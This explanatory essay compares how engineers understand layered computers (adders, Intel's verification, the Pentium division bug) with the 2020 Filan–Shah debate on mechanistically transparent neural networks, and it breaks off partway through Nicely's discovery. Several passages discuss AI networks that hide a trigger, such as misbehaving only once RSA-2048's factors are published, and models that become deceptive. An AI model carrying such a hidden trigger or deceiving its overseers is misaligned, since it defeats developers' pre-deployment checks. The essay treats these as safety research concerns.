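# How engineers understand computers and other complex machines, and what this shows about mechanistic transparency

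## What mechanistic transparency means, and how a computer is layered

A system is mechanistically transparent if people can explain its behaviour from its parts and their interactions, without relying only on watching it run. For example, a clockmaker can open a mechanical clock, follow the gears from the spring to the hands, and explain why the minute hand goes round twelve times for each turn of the hour hand. A laptop contains billions of transistors and runs millions of lines of code, far too much for one person to follow in that way, yet companies design, test and repair laptops all the time. AI researchers would like to understand neural networks similarly well. These are programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers ("weights") set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer, and nobody can tell what the program will do by reading them.

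### Filan's definition

Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, introduced the phrase "mechanistic transparency" in a June 2018 blog post (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, 2018). He wanted tools that take a trained network and produce something like pseudocode, a program in loose notation for human readers, for the algorithm the network carries out. The AI system's developers should be able to understand this pseudocode without running the system.

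The pseudocode may contain large steps, which Filan called primitives, such as "sort", "argmax" (pick the option with the highest score) or "detect cats". Each primitive must break down into further pseudocode of the same kind, and so on, ideally until the pieces of the original network are so small that a person could work out what each one does with pen and paper within an hour. Because the limit applies to each piece, a network that divided into a million different pieces of this size would meet the requirement and still take one person about 500 years to read at the bottom level, at an hour per piece and 2,000 working hours a year.

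Filan required the pseudocode to be faithful, meaning that if developers replace every primitive by its own pseudocode, all the way down, they should get back the original network, or one so close that the differences are irrelevant. He added that if the two networks differ at all, developers should presumably deploy the reconstruction, since that is the one they have exactly explained. He also allowed the tools to alter the network a little to make it easier to analyse, so long as it still performs about as well.

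The primitives must also be understandable. Filan's example of a failure is a tool that describes a 256-layer image classifier as output = f2(f1(input)), where f1 is whatever the first 128 layers do and f2 is whatever the next 128 do. (Layers here are successive stages of arithmetic, not levels of description as in a computer.) This description is faithful, since substituting in the two halves gives back exactly the original network. But it is useless, because a reader who didn't understand the network won't understand either half. Filan wanted to see edge detectors that help to find floppy ears, spheres and textures, and then those features combined in some reasonable way to judge what the picture shows.

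So the pseudocode has to divide the network in the right places. It should present each independent sub-computation as a separate unit, and a function that the network applies many times as one function with many uses. Filan's example was the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Writing out such a network as if every unit had its own separate connection to every other would hide this repetition, and a good tool should recover it. Ideally the primitives would be clear enough that developers could reuse them elsewhere for the same job.

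He did not expect every primitive to yield. It is hard to say how one recognises a laptop by sight, he observed, but given visual primitives of that sort he found it much easier to describe how he plays Tetris or even Go. A stubborn primitive in a network would at least have a known location and a known use, and developers could aim their tests at it. (Wei Dai, commenting on the post, doubted that a network trained only for capability would come apart this neatly.)

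In January 2023 Filan added a note to the post, writing that conversations with Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had probably influenced it, particularly on the distinction between ordinary and "mechanistic" interpretability. He wrote that Olah's early experiments, which later became a series of papers on "circuits" in image networks, had probably influenced it too, and apologised for not making this clear earlier. The research field is now called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes a spectrum of methods from black-box techniques, which work from outside a system, to analyses of its internals. It characterises the mechanistic approach as causal and bottom-up.

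### From a program down to its transistors

Computers have the kind of structure that Filan hoped to find in networks, because people designed them that way. The University of Maryland's *Computer organization*, a table for students, runs from applications such as editors and browsers down to electrons, with a line across the middle between software and hardware. Heuring and Jordan (2004), in *Computer Systems Design and Architecture*, list seven levels, down to semiconductor physics, and divide them in slightly different places. The number of layers matters less than the fact that engineers can define the terms of one layer using those of the layer below.

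A shopping program might add a delivery charge to the price of an order. In the program this is one line, something like `total = price + delivery`. A program called a compiler translates the line into machine instructions that load one number, load the other, add them, and store the result. Each instruction is a short pattern of ones and zeros.

The processor's units form the layer below the instructions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) describe how these units work together in the MOS 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that enable or disable other parts of the chip. If the instruction calls for an addition, the signals enable the arithmetic logic unit (ALU), which adds the contents of two registers, small stores that hold one byte (eight bits)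 each. The chip then repeats the cycle with the next instruction, which may write the result back to memory. A laptop's processor has vastly more machinery but follows a recognisably similar cycle.

The ALU contains a one-byte adder, which is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates. A gate takes one or more bits and returns one bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate returns 1 if all its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and a NAND gate returns the opposite. Each gate is made of a few transistors, which here act as electrically controlled switches, and each transistor is a particular arrangement of regions in the silicon.

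As Jonas and Kording note, an account of the processor's cycle in terms of registers and units largely leaves out what individual transistors do. This works because a register or an adder is a module, a part with a defined job that a person can understand largely apart from the rest. A module's interface is the stated rules for what it accepts and returns. An engineer who wants to use an adder needs to know that it returns the sum of two numbers, how wide the numbers may be and how long the answer takes, and can leave the gates to somebody else. Chip designers divide their work this way. In standard-cell design, one engineer treats gates purely as logical functions while another works on the physical layout of the transistors inside them.

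Layers have interfaces too. The interface between the hardware and all the software above it is the list of instructions that the processor accepts, with the effect of each. A programmer can write software using this list without having seen the chip. Teaching follows the same boundary. According to O'Reilly's *C Programming*, an appendix to *Digital Design and Computer Architecture*, the textbook starts with transistors and moves up through gates to logic design, then skips up to architecture (the machine as a programmer sees it) and works back down to microarchitecture (the arrangement of units that carries the instructions out).

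Engineers also have a description with no such grouping. A netlist is a complete list of a circuit's components and the connections between them, and with the behaviour of each component added, software can simulate the circuit from it. A one-bit adder can be built from nine NAND gates, so an eight-bit adder can be built from 72. A netlist that numbers these gates from 1 to 72 in no particular order contains the whole logic of the circuit, but a reader could study it for a long time without noticing that the circuit adds. Each gate is easy to understand, but the netlist doesn't show what the gates do together. In Filan's 128-layer split, by contrast, nobody understands either of the two parts. Both descriptions lack an intermediate level, which for the adder would show that the 72 gates form eight copies of a one-bit adder.

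### Eight rows instead of 131,072

A full adder adds one column of two binary numbers. It takes three bits: a digit from each number (a and b) and a carry from the column to the right. It returns a sum digit and a carry for the column to the left. Three bits have only eight combinations, so a truth table with eight rows describes the adder's whole behaviour.

| a | b | Carry in | Ones among the inputs | Carry out | Sum |
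|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | two | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | two | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | two | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | three | 1 | 1 |

Every row satisfies a + b + carry in = sum + 2 × carry out, so the two output bits give, in binary, the number of ones among the inputs.

A ripple-carry adder for eight-bit numbers is a row of eight full adders, with the carry out of each wired to the carry in of the next. When the inputs are 11 and 6, which end in 1011 and 0110 in binary, the rightmost full adder receives 1 and 0, so its sum digit is 1 and it carries nothing. The second receives 1 and 1, so its sum digit is 0 and it carries 1. The third receives 0, 1 and the carry, so its sum digit is also 0 and it carries 1. The fourth receives 1, 0 and the carry, with the same result. The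 fifth receives only the carry, so its sum digit is 1. The answer is 10001, or 17.

Does the chain give the right answer for every input? An engineer could try them all. There are two eight-bit numbers and one initial carry, which makes 17 input bits and 2^17 = 131,072 combinations. The alternative is to check the eight rows of the table and then reason about the chain. Number the cells from 0 to 7, starting at the right, and write c_i for the carry into cell i and s_i for its sum digit. The table guarantees, for each cell,

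a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 2c_(i+1)

A digit in column i is worth 2^i, so multiply each cell's equation by 2^i and add up all eight. The carries on the left come to c_0 + 2c_1 + 4c_2 and so on up to 128c_7. Those on the right come to 2c_1 + 4c_2 and so on up to 256c_8. Everything they share cancels, which leaves

A + B + c_0 = S + 256c_8

where A, B and S are the full eight-bit numbers. That is addition, for all 131,072 inputs at once, from eight rows and a rule about wiring. The saving grows with the machine. A 64-bit adder of the same kind has 129 input bits, or about 7 × 10^38 combinations, and trying a billion of them every second would take some 2 × 10^22 years. The table still has eight rows.

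The shortcut depends on three assumptions. The cells must be identical for one table to cover them all, though checking eight different cells separately would still take only 64 rows. The engineer must know how the cells are connected, because a carry wire that runs to the wrong cell ruins the cancellation even if every cell works correctly. And there must be no hidden interactions, so that each cell's output depends only on its three present inputs. The table also leaves out timing. In a common gate design, the first cell needs three gate delays and each later one adds two, so an eight-bit sum can take 17 gate delays to settle. A circuit that uses the result sooner may get a wrong answer even if all eight cells work correctly.

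People who test manufactured chips write such assumptions down. *Detection of multiple faults in two-dimensional ILAs* (Schlag and Ferguson, 1995) studies iterative logic arrays, which are circuits of identical cells in a regular pattern, such as the ripple-carry adder. A standard model in this work allows at most one faulty cell. The fault may change that cell's outputs in any way, provided that it is permanent and the outputs still depend only on the present inputs. Under this model, eight tests are enough for a ripple-carry adder of any length. In six of the table's eight rows, the carry out equals the carry in, so a tester can put every cell in the same row at once, using one test per row. The other two rows can alternate along the chain, because each produces the carry that the other needs, and two tests cover both arrangements. The tester sees a wrong sum digit directly, and can detect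 a wrong carry because it makes the next cell's sum digit wrong.

Schlag and Ferguson point out that when several cells are faulty, the array can still have a correct truth table, because neighbouring cells can use any code on the wire between them as long as both use the same one. Suppose cell 3 inverts its carry output, sending 0 for 1 and 1 for 0, and cell 4 has the matching fault and treats a 0 as a carry. All 131,072 sums come out right, but the circuit does not consist of eight full adders, and a technician who replaced cell 4 with a good one would make the array give wrong sums.

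### Mechanism, prediction and single answers

Exhaustive testing would therefore establish what that circuit does without correcting a wrong belief about how it does it. Predicting a system's output generally requires little knowledge of its mechanism. Anyone who learned addition at school can predict the output of a working adder without having heard of a logic gate. Understanding the mechanism also doesn't always let someone predict the output. A minimax chess program searches through moves and replies and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. A programmer can understand every line of its code and still have no idea what it will play next without running it.

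Mechanistic transparency also differs from being able to explain a single output. The trace of 11 + 6 gives a true and complete reason for one answer, but it covers only one input out of 131,072. In the discussion of Filan's *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), a commenter suggested, and Filan agreed, that the mechanistic approach concerns a program's internal structure and how it behaves on arbitrary inputs, while the more usual kind of interpretability concerns why a system did something on a particular input. Quicksort (a short sorting procedure) and a small decision tree would count as mechanistically transparent. A person who shows their work in an exam may be interpretable without being mechanistically transparent.

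The commenter then imagined a human and a minimax program playing chess. The human explains a queen move by saying they wanted to be more aggressive and plan to bring the bishop in next. The program's explanation is that it analysed 918,912 moves and countermoves and that this move had the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the human's explanation was more likely to expose specific errors about chess. He thought the program's was better for exposing errors in the method of thinking, because it applies across board positions, is less likely to have been made up afterwards, and suggests a direct fix, which is to search further ahead.

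He was interested in a system's method rather than its single moves because he worried about untried inputs. He wanted developers to find out before deployment whether a system could cause human extinction, and whether it might try to, in situations they had no way to simulate. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ordinary size for an image classifier, has about 1.2 million input bits, compared with 129 for the 64-bit adder, so trying inputs one at a time is hopeless. An argument from parts would avoid this problem, if networks have parts that support one. In the same discussion, though, Filan and a critic at first disagreed about whether anyone understands even a laptop in this way.

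## The 2020 argument over whether anyone understands a laptop

Filan wrote in his 2020 post that he wasn't sure how to build a safe AI system and had no favourite approach. He wanted people to understand whatever systems companies do build, and he hoped developers would use that understanding to check trained systems before deployment and not release any they found dangerous. He assumed they would run such a check if it was simple, since catastrophes are usually bad for developers too. When a reader asked whether the check could catch every unsafe system, he replied that he imagined tools that return "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", and that the question was how often they would have to return "don't know".

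Filan preferred inspection to testing because developers can't simulate some situations. Some are too complicated, such as everything that might happen to the chief executive of Amazon. Others depend on the finished system, because people will learn from its predictions or look for ways to exploit it. He also gave the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody had factored. A network won't see the factors during training but might see them after deployment. It could recognise them by multiplying them together, so it could contain a routine that makes it misbehave only after somebody publishes them. Developers couldn't trigger this routine in any test, but someone who could read the network's mechanism might find it.

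Filan disagreed with an easier plan, which was to start with weak systems, watch what they do, and make them more powerful in small steps, fixing problems along the way. At some point developers will use a system of a given power for the first time, and problems might appear suddenly, with no warning signs in the previous system. He was less sure that his own plan was possible. He listed the criticism that nobody may be able to extract the necessary information from a typical network in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

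### From one person to a company

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who ran the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that analysing networks was useful and that more people should do it. But he did not think it would prevent catastrophes in the way Filan described, because mechanistic transparency seemed to him incredibly difficult to achieve. He wrote that despite a lot of training in computer science, he didn't think he understood how a laptop works at a mechanistic level. Yet a laptop ought to be an easy case, because it has three advantages that neural networks lack: engineers made it to be understandable to humans, human civilisation as a whole does understand it mechanistically, and people have put a lot of effort into good teaching materials about its components.

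Filan replied that he was asking for a system to be transparent only to its developers, not to everyone with training in the relevant field. As far as he knew, laptops could meet that standard.

Shah didn't accept this yet. He wrote that he would be shocked if anyone understood mechanistically how a laptop loads a website, down to the gates. He would be surprised if anyone understood even how it boots up, since that person would have to know all of the hardware and the entire BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine. His doubt is understandable. To load a page, the browser has to look up an address, the operating system hands the request to a Wi-Fi chip that runs its own software, and when the reply arrives the browser has to decrypt it, lay out the page and get the graphics hardware to draw it. Different people made these pieces, and each runs on circuits that somebody else designed.

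Filan answered that nobody needs to know all this. People should be able to understand the intermediate-level sub-systems and how they combine to make the laptop work. Their understanding of each sub-system has to be pretty complete, but not totally so. For laptops, he thought, a simple allowance for random errors would be enough. Somebody has to be in charge of the lowest level, which in a network means the neurons, because the account of the sub-systems depends on it. But no single person has to understand all the neurons, or even all the sub-systems.

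At this point Shah gave up the example. He wrote that he had been trying to convey that mechanistic transparency is hard, not that it requires a single person to understand everything. Filan still couldn't see why it was hard. In his sense of the term, he said, laptops were acceptably transparent to the companies that create them, and he asked whether Shah thought this was wrong. Shah said no, and that this was why he wanted to stop using the example. (He mentioned another, in which nineteenth-century scientists receive a laptop, but said that it overstated the difficulty.)

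Filan was right about this, and Shah gave up little by conceding it. Shah had already said in his opening comment that humanity as a whole has a mechanistic understanding of laptops, so the two never disagreed about what people know collectively. They disagreed for a few comments about whether Shah's ignorance of his own laptop counted against Filan's proposal, which it doesn't. For the eight-bit adder, one engineer can check the truth table of a single cell while another checks how the cells are connected. If both are right, the circuit adds correctly, even if neither has looked at the other's work. They do have to agree on what the signals between cells mean, such as which signal on the carry wire means 1.

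Even if an organisation can divide the understanding among its members, reaching that understanding may take a great deal of work, or nobody may know where to make the divisions. So Shah could drop the laptop example and keep his conclusion.

### Built from modules, or fallen out of the sky

Another commenter asked Shah why it mattered that nobody can trace how a website works down to the logic gates. The commenter argued that knowing a laptop's mechanism is obviously useful for debugging it, and that people try to understand complex systems even though they can almost never hold all the details in their heads at once. At most, the commenter said, Shah had shown that mechanistic transparency is hard in the limit, not that it is worse than other approaches.

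Shah thought the difficulty of telling whether an arbitrary network is dangerous was enough reason for researchers to work on a different problem. He quoted Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, who had written that if somebody can hand you any model and you have to work out whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost". Hubinger wanted developers to design the training process to avoid situations in which a model might become deceptive.

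The commenter then pointed out that engineers developed laptops slowly, over years of research. Presumably people could build up an understanding of neural networks in the same way, without needing a method that works on arbitrary systems.

This cleared up the misunderstanding. Shah replied that developers might come to understand an AI system in two different ways. They might build a few small neural modules that each do one thing, understand those, use them to build modules that do bigger things, and repeat the process until they have a powerful system. Shah agreed that this would give them the kind of transparency that laptop companies have. But he had taken the post to mean that developers train the whole network at once, with some pressure towards a modular structure, and only then try to understand it. He compared this to a laptop that "fell out of the sky" before anybody had ever made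 one. He objected mainly to this second approach.

The builder of the eight-bit adder knows how the gates are grouped before the circuit exists, and can start checking immediately. Someone who receives the same circuit as an unordered netlist first has to search for the grouping, and may not know what to look for.

Shah had read the post correctly. Filan wanted developers to regularise networks for transparency during training, which means adding a term that favours transparent networks to the score that training optimises. He thought it might be hard to design networks by hand that were both very transparent and capable. At the time, he was researching how to make networks modular and identify the modules afterwards. Developers who train a network this way know more about it than they would about a laptop that fell from the sky, because they know what structure they rewarded. They have reason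 to expect modules, but they still have to find out where the modules are and what each one does, whereas a laptop company doesn't have to find the adder in its own processor. So the agreement that companies understand their laptops supports Filan's claim that understanding can be divided among people, but it is little evidence about whether his method would produce that understanding.

Shah also objected to building from understood modules, because developers who made their modules one at a time would be much less competitive than those who trained everything end to end. As a compromise, he suggested training a moderately capable system end to end, working out what all its modules do, and using those modules when training a more capable one. Somebody would still have to analyse a system trained end to end, but it would be a smaller one, and the next system would start with some known parts.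 Further training could change what those parts do, so developers would have to freeze them or check them again, a difficulty the exchange did not discuss.

### What it would cost

Shah's other main objection was cost, and Filan agreed that cost mattered. He explained that he had meant allowing developers to find out whether a system was dangerous at a manageable cost, and that he wouldn't be very excited about an approach that was bound to be prohibitively expensive.

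In Shah's best case, a network is nicely modular and the effort to understand it grows in proportion to its size. He thought faster growth was more likely, because he didn't expect human-interpretable modules to be easy to identify, even in networks that have them. The effort was already large, since Chris Olah's team at OpenAI had spent several years on one image classifier and was, in Shah's words, "maybe getting close to a mechanistic-ish understanding of it". Even if Filan's research on modularity worked out perfectly, Shah wrote, a system that developers understood might cost 100 times as much as one they didn't, which seemed prohibitive.

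Filan agreed that 100 times was probably too expensive. He suspected that Shah had based the figure on the work at OpenAI, in which case it was too high, since that team had presumably learned a lot about what to look for. Shah answered that he had "just pulled a number out of nowhere", and that an estimate based on existing efforts would be far higher. By his estimate, training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50, and researchers had probably spent around 10 person-years on understanding one such classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that came to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

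Shah listed several things that would lower the ratio. He thought counting researchers' time in the cost of training would change it by a factor of at most 2, at least once computing costs overtook salaries, and counting the search for good training settings would also change it by at most a factor of 2. He suggested, without much confidence, a factor of 10 for the cost of collecting data. He also considered a less efficient training program, but expected developers of important systems to have already made the obvious savings. If all three reductions apply in full, the ratio falls to 50,000 / (2 × 2 × 10) = 1,250, still more than ten times the figure he had made up.

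The 50,000 figure compares a first attempt at understanding with a routine repetition of training. The $50 covers running a known recipe but not the years of research behind it, while the 10 person-years include inventing methods that later teams can reuse. Shah himself said that future efforts would presumably cost less. The figure also errs in the other direction, because the 10 person-years had not produced a complete understanding. The estimate supports the claim that understanding one classifier in 2020 was vastly more expensive than training it. It's much weaker evidence about the cost of understanding a second classifier, let alone a different kind of network. Shah and Filan also disagreed about other kinds of networks. Shah expected them to be harder to understand, especially ones that outperform people, and mentioned move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts.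 Filan thought that planning was much more likely than image recognition to involve crisp algorithms that people can write down as mathematics.

### How the ratio changes with size

Filan's stronger reply was that the effort of training a network grows more than proportionally with its size. Each training step takes time proportional to the size of the network, and a larger network has more parameters (its adjustable numbers, mostly weights), so it presumably needs more steps as well. Shah had supposed that if understanding a network gets harder in proportion to its size, the effort of understanding it relative to training it might stay the same.

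To put a number on this, Filan turned to a paper on scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier that year. Scaling laws are formulas for how a model's error falls as developers increase its size, its data or the computing power for training. In Filan's rounded figures, a language model's error falls as C^(-0.05) when only the training cost C limits it, and as N^(-0.08) when only the number of parameters N does. If one sets these equal, then

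C^0.05 = N^0.08, so C = N^(0.08/0.05) = N^1.6

Filan said it was not at all obvious to him that one can equate the two, and his caution was reasonable. The same paper also directly estimated that the best model size for a computing budget C grows as C^0.73, which means that compute grows as model size to the power of only about 1.4.

Later work raised it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that, to make the best use of a computing budget, developers should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. If the data grows in step with N, the cost therefore grows as N × N, and the exponent is 2. (Developers often use even more data than this, since a smaller model is cheaper to run once they have trained it,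 and then they spend still more on each parameter.)

A higher exponent for training cost helps Filan's argument, because the cost of understanding can then grow faster without outpacing the cost of training. Suppose a network costs $50 to train and $2.5 million to understand, as in Shah's figures, and developers then build one with 100 times as many parameters. Training the larger network costs about $79,000 if the exponent is 1.6, and $500,000 if it is 2. The table shows the cost of understanding the larger network under three assumptions, and the ratio of that cost to each training cost.

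| Cost of understanding grows as | Cost for the larger network | Ratio if training grows as N^1.6 | Ratio if training grows as N^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | $250 million | about 3,200 | 500 |
| N^1.6 | about $4 billion | 50,000 | about 7,900 |
| N^2 | $25 billion | about 315,000 | 50,000 |

These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, since the starting figures come from an image classifier and the exponents from language models. They show that the dispute depends on whether the cost of understanding grows more slowly than the cost of training, because the ratio improves only if it does. Neither Filan nor Shah had measured how fast the cost of understanding grows. Even in the top row, where the ratio falls a hundredfold if the exponent is 2, explaining a network that cost half a million dollars to train would cost $250 million.

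Filan concluded that the effort of understanding a network could grow as a modest power of the number of neurons, but certainly not exponentially. Shah called this a reasonable estimate, though he would have counted parameters rather than neurons, because a neuron with more inputs is probably harder to understand. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of neurons, but it roughly quadruples the number of connections, and so of parameters, if each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

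Filan showed that proportional growth in the effort would not keep the ratio fixed. Shah accepted that the effort needed to understand a model could grow more slowly than the effort needed to train it, though he doubted that it would. Filan did not show that the effort of understanding grows slowly enough to be manageable. Shah had a good argument that this effort was enormous in 2020, but his only support for faster-than-proportional growth was his expectation that modules would be hard to find.

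### Abstractions that leak

Shah warned that even if developers managed to describe every module, the descriptions would still be wrong in places, because all abstractions are leaky. An abstraction leaks when it leaves out a detail that matters to whoever relies on it. "Returns the sum of two numbers" describes an adder well until another circuit reads the output before the carries have settled. Shah argued that the flaws in a hierarchy of such descriptions can hide exactly the problems that developers are looking for. He compared this to programming. Someone who writes a program without using anybody else's code presumably understands it mechanistically, but the program still commonly has bugs.

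Filan proposed changing the module instead of the description. If developers have a model of a module, and everything would be fine if the module worked that way, they can train the module to fit the model better. He hoped that if they retrained the modules independently, any remaining errors would be uncorrelated and would make the system perform a bit worse rather than fail catastrophically. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two modules to fail together, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the errors are independent, the catastrophe happens once in a million uses, but if the same inputs always make both modules fail, it happens once in 1,000.

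Shah replied that if the model of a module runs fast enough, developers could use it in place of the module, much as Filan had suggested for whole networks in 2018. But Shah guessed that this wouldn't work very well. He thought abstractions leak because there are no good non-leaky ones, so a module that exactly matched its simple description would probably do its job worse.

Retraining also has to account for modules that depend on each other's quirks, like the two adder cells whose faults cancel out. Correcting only one cell breaks a working circuit, but a developer who knows the code on the wire between them can safely correct both. Filan's method could therefore work where people have good descriptions of both the modules and their interfaces. Neither Filan nor Shah had empirical results showing whether a trained network has interfaces that anyone can describe so exactly. Shah's programming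 example does show that people can understand each part and still make mistakes, so developers would still need to test.

Shah also argued that researchers in 2020 already had concepts for what their networks were doing, because the networks were worse than people at most things. A superhuman system might use concepts that nobody has. Filan couldn't think of a way around this, though he hoped that people could reuse the new concepts in other systems once they understood them. Shah also thought that images are an unusually convenient input because people are used to them. Filan answered that specialists in most fields understand the inputs to their systems. They could use the inputs to understand the outputs of the first modules, then use those outputs to understand the next modules, and so on through the network. Shah replied that AI systems would become superhuman much sooner in areas that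 don't come naturally to people, such as DNA and protein folding. Filan's procedure works as long as people can understand every step, but Shah thought they might get stuck at one.

Filan eventually asked how transparency research could help if transparency was as hard to achieve as Shah believed, and Shah suggested three uses. First, a law could forbid systems above some amount of computing power unless they are mechanistically transparent, and research would make such a law cheaper to follow. Second, researchers could train a system that they expect to be deceptive but too weak to do much harm, and show the deception in its mechanism. This would be more convincing than deceptive behaviour alone, which might be a strange bug. Third, they could train small models in a particular environment and check whether they had learned some prohibited way of thinking. Filan doubted that the law would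 look attractive if transparency barely worked or was very expensive, but he thought the other ideas made sense. Expense matters less for those ideas because the models can be small.

Filan and Shah agreed that the companies understand laptops, but neither described how a company does it. Filan had said he was no laptop expert, and Shah's doubts about websites and booting were an educated guess about what other people know. They are plausibly right, but how complete a company's understanding is can only be learned from how its engineers design a processor, divide the work and check the result.

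## How a chip company comes to understand its own processor

Designing a new processor at Intel takes more than 500 engineers two to three years, followed by 9 to 12 months of work on the first manufactured chips, according to *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009). Over that time the team produces several descriptions of the processor, each more detailed than the last, and spends much of its effort checking that they agree.

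### From the specification to the first chips

The team starts from a specification, which lists the processor's instructions and their effects. The instruction descriptions for Intel's main line of processors fill two volumes. A new design has to run old software, so most of the specification exists before the project starts. But Kaivola and colleagues found that it often leaves some behaviour undefined where the new chip has to match the old ones. Engineers then have to work out the required behaviour from older chips and the software that runs on them.

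Designers then write the processor as code in a hardware description language. The code is written at register-transfer level (RTL), meaning that it specifies what each register will hold after the next clock tick, given what the registers hold now. An adder may be a single line such as `sum = a + b`. Intel divides a processor core into four large modules called clusters. One fetches instructions and translates them into simpler microinstructions, one schedules these, one executes them, and one handles memory. Each takes a few hundred thousand lines of code. The core also has microcode, a set of small built-in programs for complicated instructions such as cosine. Kaivola and colleagues consider the microcode about as complex as a cluster.

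Clusters are also the smallest parts with clean, well-documented interfaces. A designer can look up which signals the memory cluster accepts, but may have to ask the cluster's engineers how two units inside it work together.

A synthesis tool turns RTL into gates, much as a compiler turns a program into instructions. It selects which kind of adder to build for `a + b`, and the designer doesn't need to know which. The result is an enormous netlist that nobody reads from end to end. Engineers draw some circuits themselves to make them faster, so somebody does know the gates in those circuits. In either case, equivalence-checking software proves that the gates compute the same logic as the RTL. The company can therefore rely on a netlist even if no employee could explain why it contains those particular gates.

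Physical designers arrange the transistors and wires on the silicon, though software again does most of the placing. They know things that RTL designers can mostly ignore, such as how long a signal takes to cross the chip. Other programs work out which circuit the finished drawing contains, compare it with the netlist, and calculate whether every signal arrives before the next clock tick. The factory's engineers supply the transistor models used in these calculations. They know how to make transistors but may know very little about the processor's instructions.

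The team then sends the design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The first chips can usually boot an operating system. Engineers use them to look for design mistakes that the earlier checks missed, including problems caused by electrical effects that the models left out. The chips run far faster than any simulation, but engineers can no longer watch every internal signal, so the cause of a failure is harder to find. Every copy of the chip shares the same design mistakes, but manufacturing defects vary, so the factory also has to test each chip for them.

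### Why testing cannot cover every case

At Intel, a separate organisation within the project checks the design, starting work at the same time as the designers. Its engineers, called validators, run the RTL in simulation and compare the results with a reference model, a simpler program that specifies what the hardware should do. They list all the interesting situations they can think of, then run random inputs, weighted towards those situations, until most of them have occurred. They hope the same runs will also hit situations nobody thought of. Kaivola and colleagues write that this works very well in practice and leads to remarkably clean designs.

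But testing leaves almost every case untried. At a billion tests a second, trying every pair of inputs to the 64-bit adder would take more than 10^22 years. Intel's widest floating-point numbers (numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation) have 80 bits, so there are 2^160 pairs of them, about four billion times as many as pairs of 64-bit numbers.

Before tape-out, engineers run far fewer than a billion tests a second, because they have to simulate the chip. A simulation of the whole Core i7, Intel's top processor in 2009, ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the chip ran at 2.66 billion. At 2.5 cycles a second, one simulation would need about 34 years to cover one second of the chip's running time. Intel ran simulations on many servers, but together they covered no more than a few minutes of running time.

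An engineer could avoid such numbers for the ripple-carry adder by reasoning about its parts. Designers of a divider can do the same, but the result is only as reliable as their reasoning. Intel shipped several million chips with a flaw caused by a mistake in such reasoning.

### How the Pentium divided

Intel released the Pentium in 1993. Its predecessor, the 486, produced one bit of a quotient at each step of a division. The Pentium produced two, using a method called SRT division, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the 1950s.

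The hard part of long division is guessing the next digit. SRT allows a slightly wrong guess because the quotient may contain negative digits. Suppose someone divides 667 by 23 and guesses 3 for the first digit. This is too high, since 3 × 23 = 69 and 66 − 69 = −3, but they can still bring down the 7, which gives −30 + 7 = −23. The next digit is therefore −1, and the quotient is 30 − 1 = 29, which is correct.

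The Pentium worked in base 4, with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If d is the divisor and p_k is the remainder before step k, the chip chose a digit q_k and calculated

p_(k+1) = 4(p_k − q_k d)

The method can't correct every wrong guess. Edelman explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (1997) that the digits from step k onwards have to add up to p_k/d. Their sum is at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + ... = 8/3, so the remainder must stay between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. If it leaves that range, no choice of later digits can give the right quotient.

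The chip looked up each digit of the quotient in a table of 2,048 cells, using the first seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor. Intel put 0 in the cells at the top and bottom of the table, which no remainder was supposed to reach. But five cells at the upper edge also contained 0 when they should have contained 2. If the remainder is almost 8/3 times the divisor, the digit 2 makes the next remainder almost 4 × (8/3 − 2) = 8/3 times the divisor, which is still in range. The digit 0 makes it more than ten times the divisor, and the rest of the quotient is wrong.

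The best-known example is 4,195,835 / 3,145,727. The correct answer is 1.333820449..., but a faulty Pentium returned 1.333739068..., which is wrong from the fifth significant digit. If the user multiplied this answer by 3,145,727 and subtracted the result from 4,195,835, the chip gave 256 instead of 0. The divisor is 3 × 2^20 − 1, which in binary, scaled to lie between 1 and 2, is 1.0 followed by twenty 1s. Every divisor that triggers the fault starts with one of five patterns, in this case 1.0111, followed by at least six 1s.

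Even with such a divisor, most divisions came out right. Edelman proves that the remainder can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and few divisions pass through both cells. About one random pair of numbers in 9 billion gave a wrong answer. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, 1994), published in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, put the top speed of a 100 MHz Pentium at 220 billion divisions a day. At that speed, a chip doing nothing but random divisions would have made an error about once an hour, and someone would have had to check the answers to notice.

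### How Thomas Nicely found the fault

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, was counting prime numbers and adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. He ran the calculation on several computers and added a Pentium in March 1994. In June his count of primes disagreed with the published value. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) recalls spending the summer searching some 3,000 lines of his own code. He found that his compiler was producing faulty instructions, and for some time he thought this fully explained the discrepancy.

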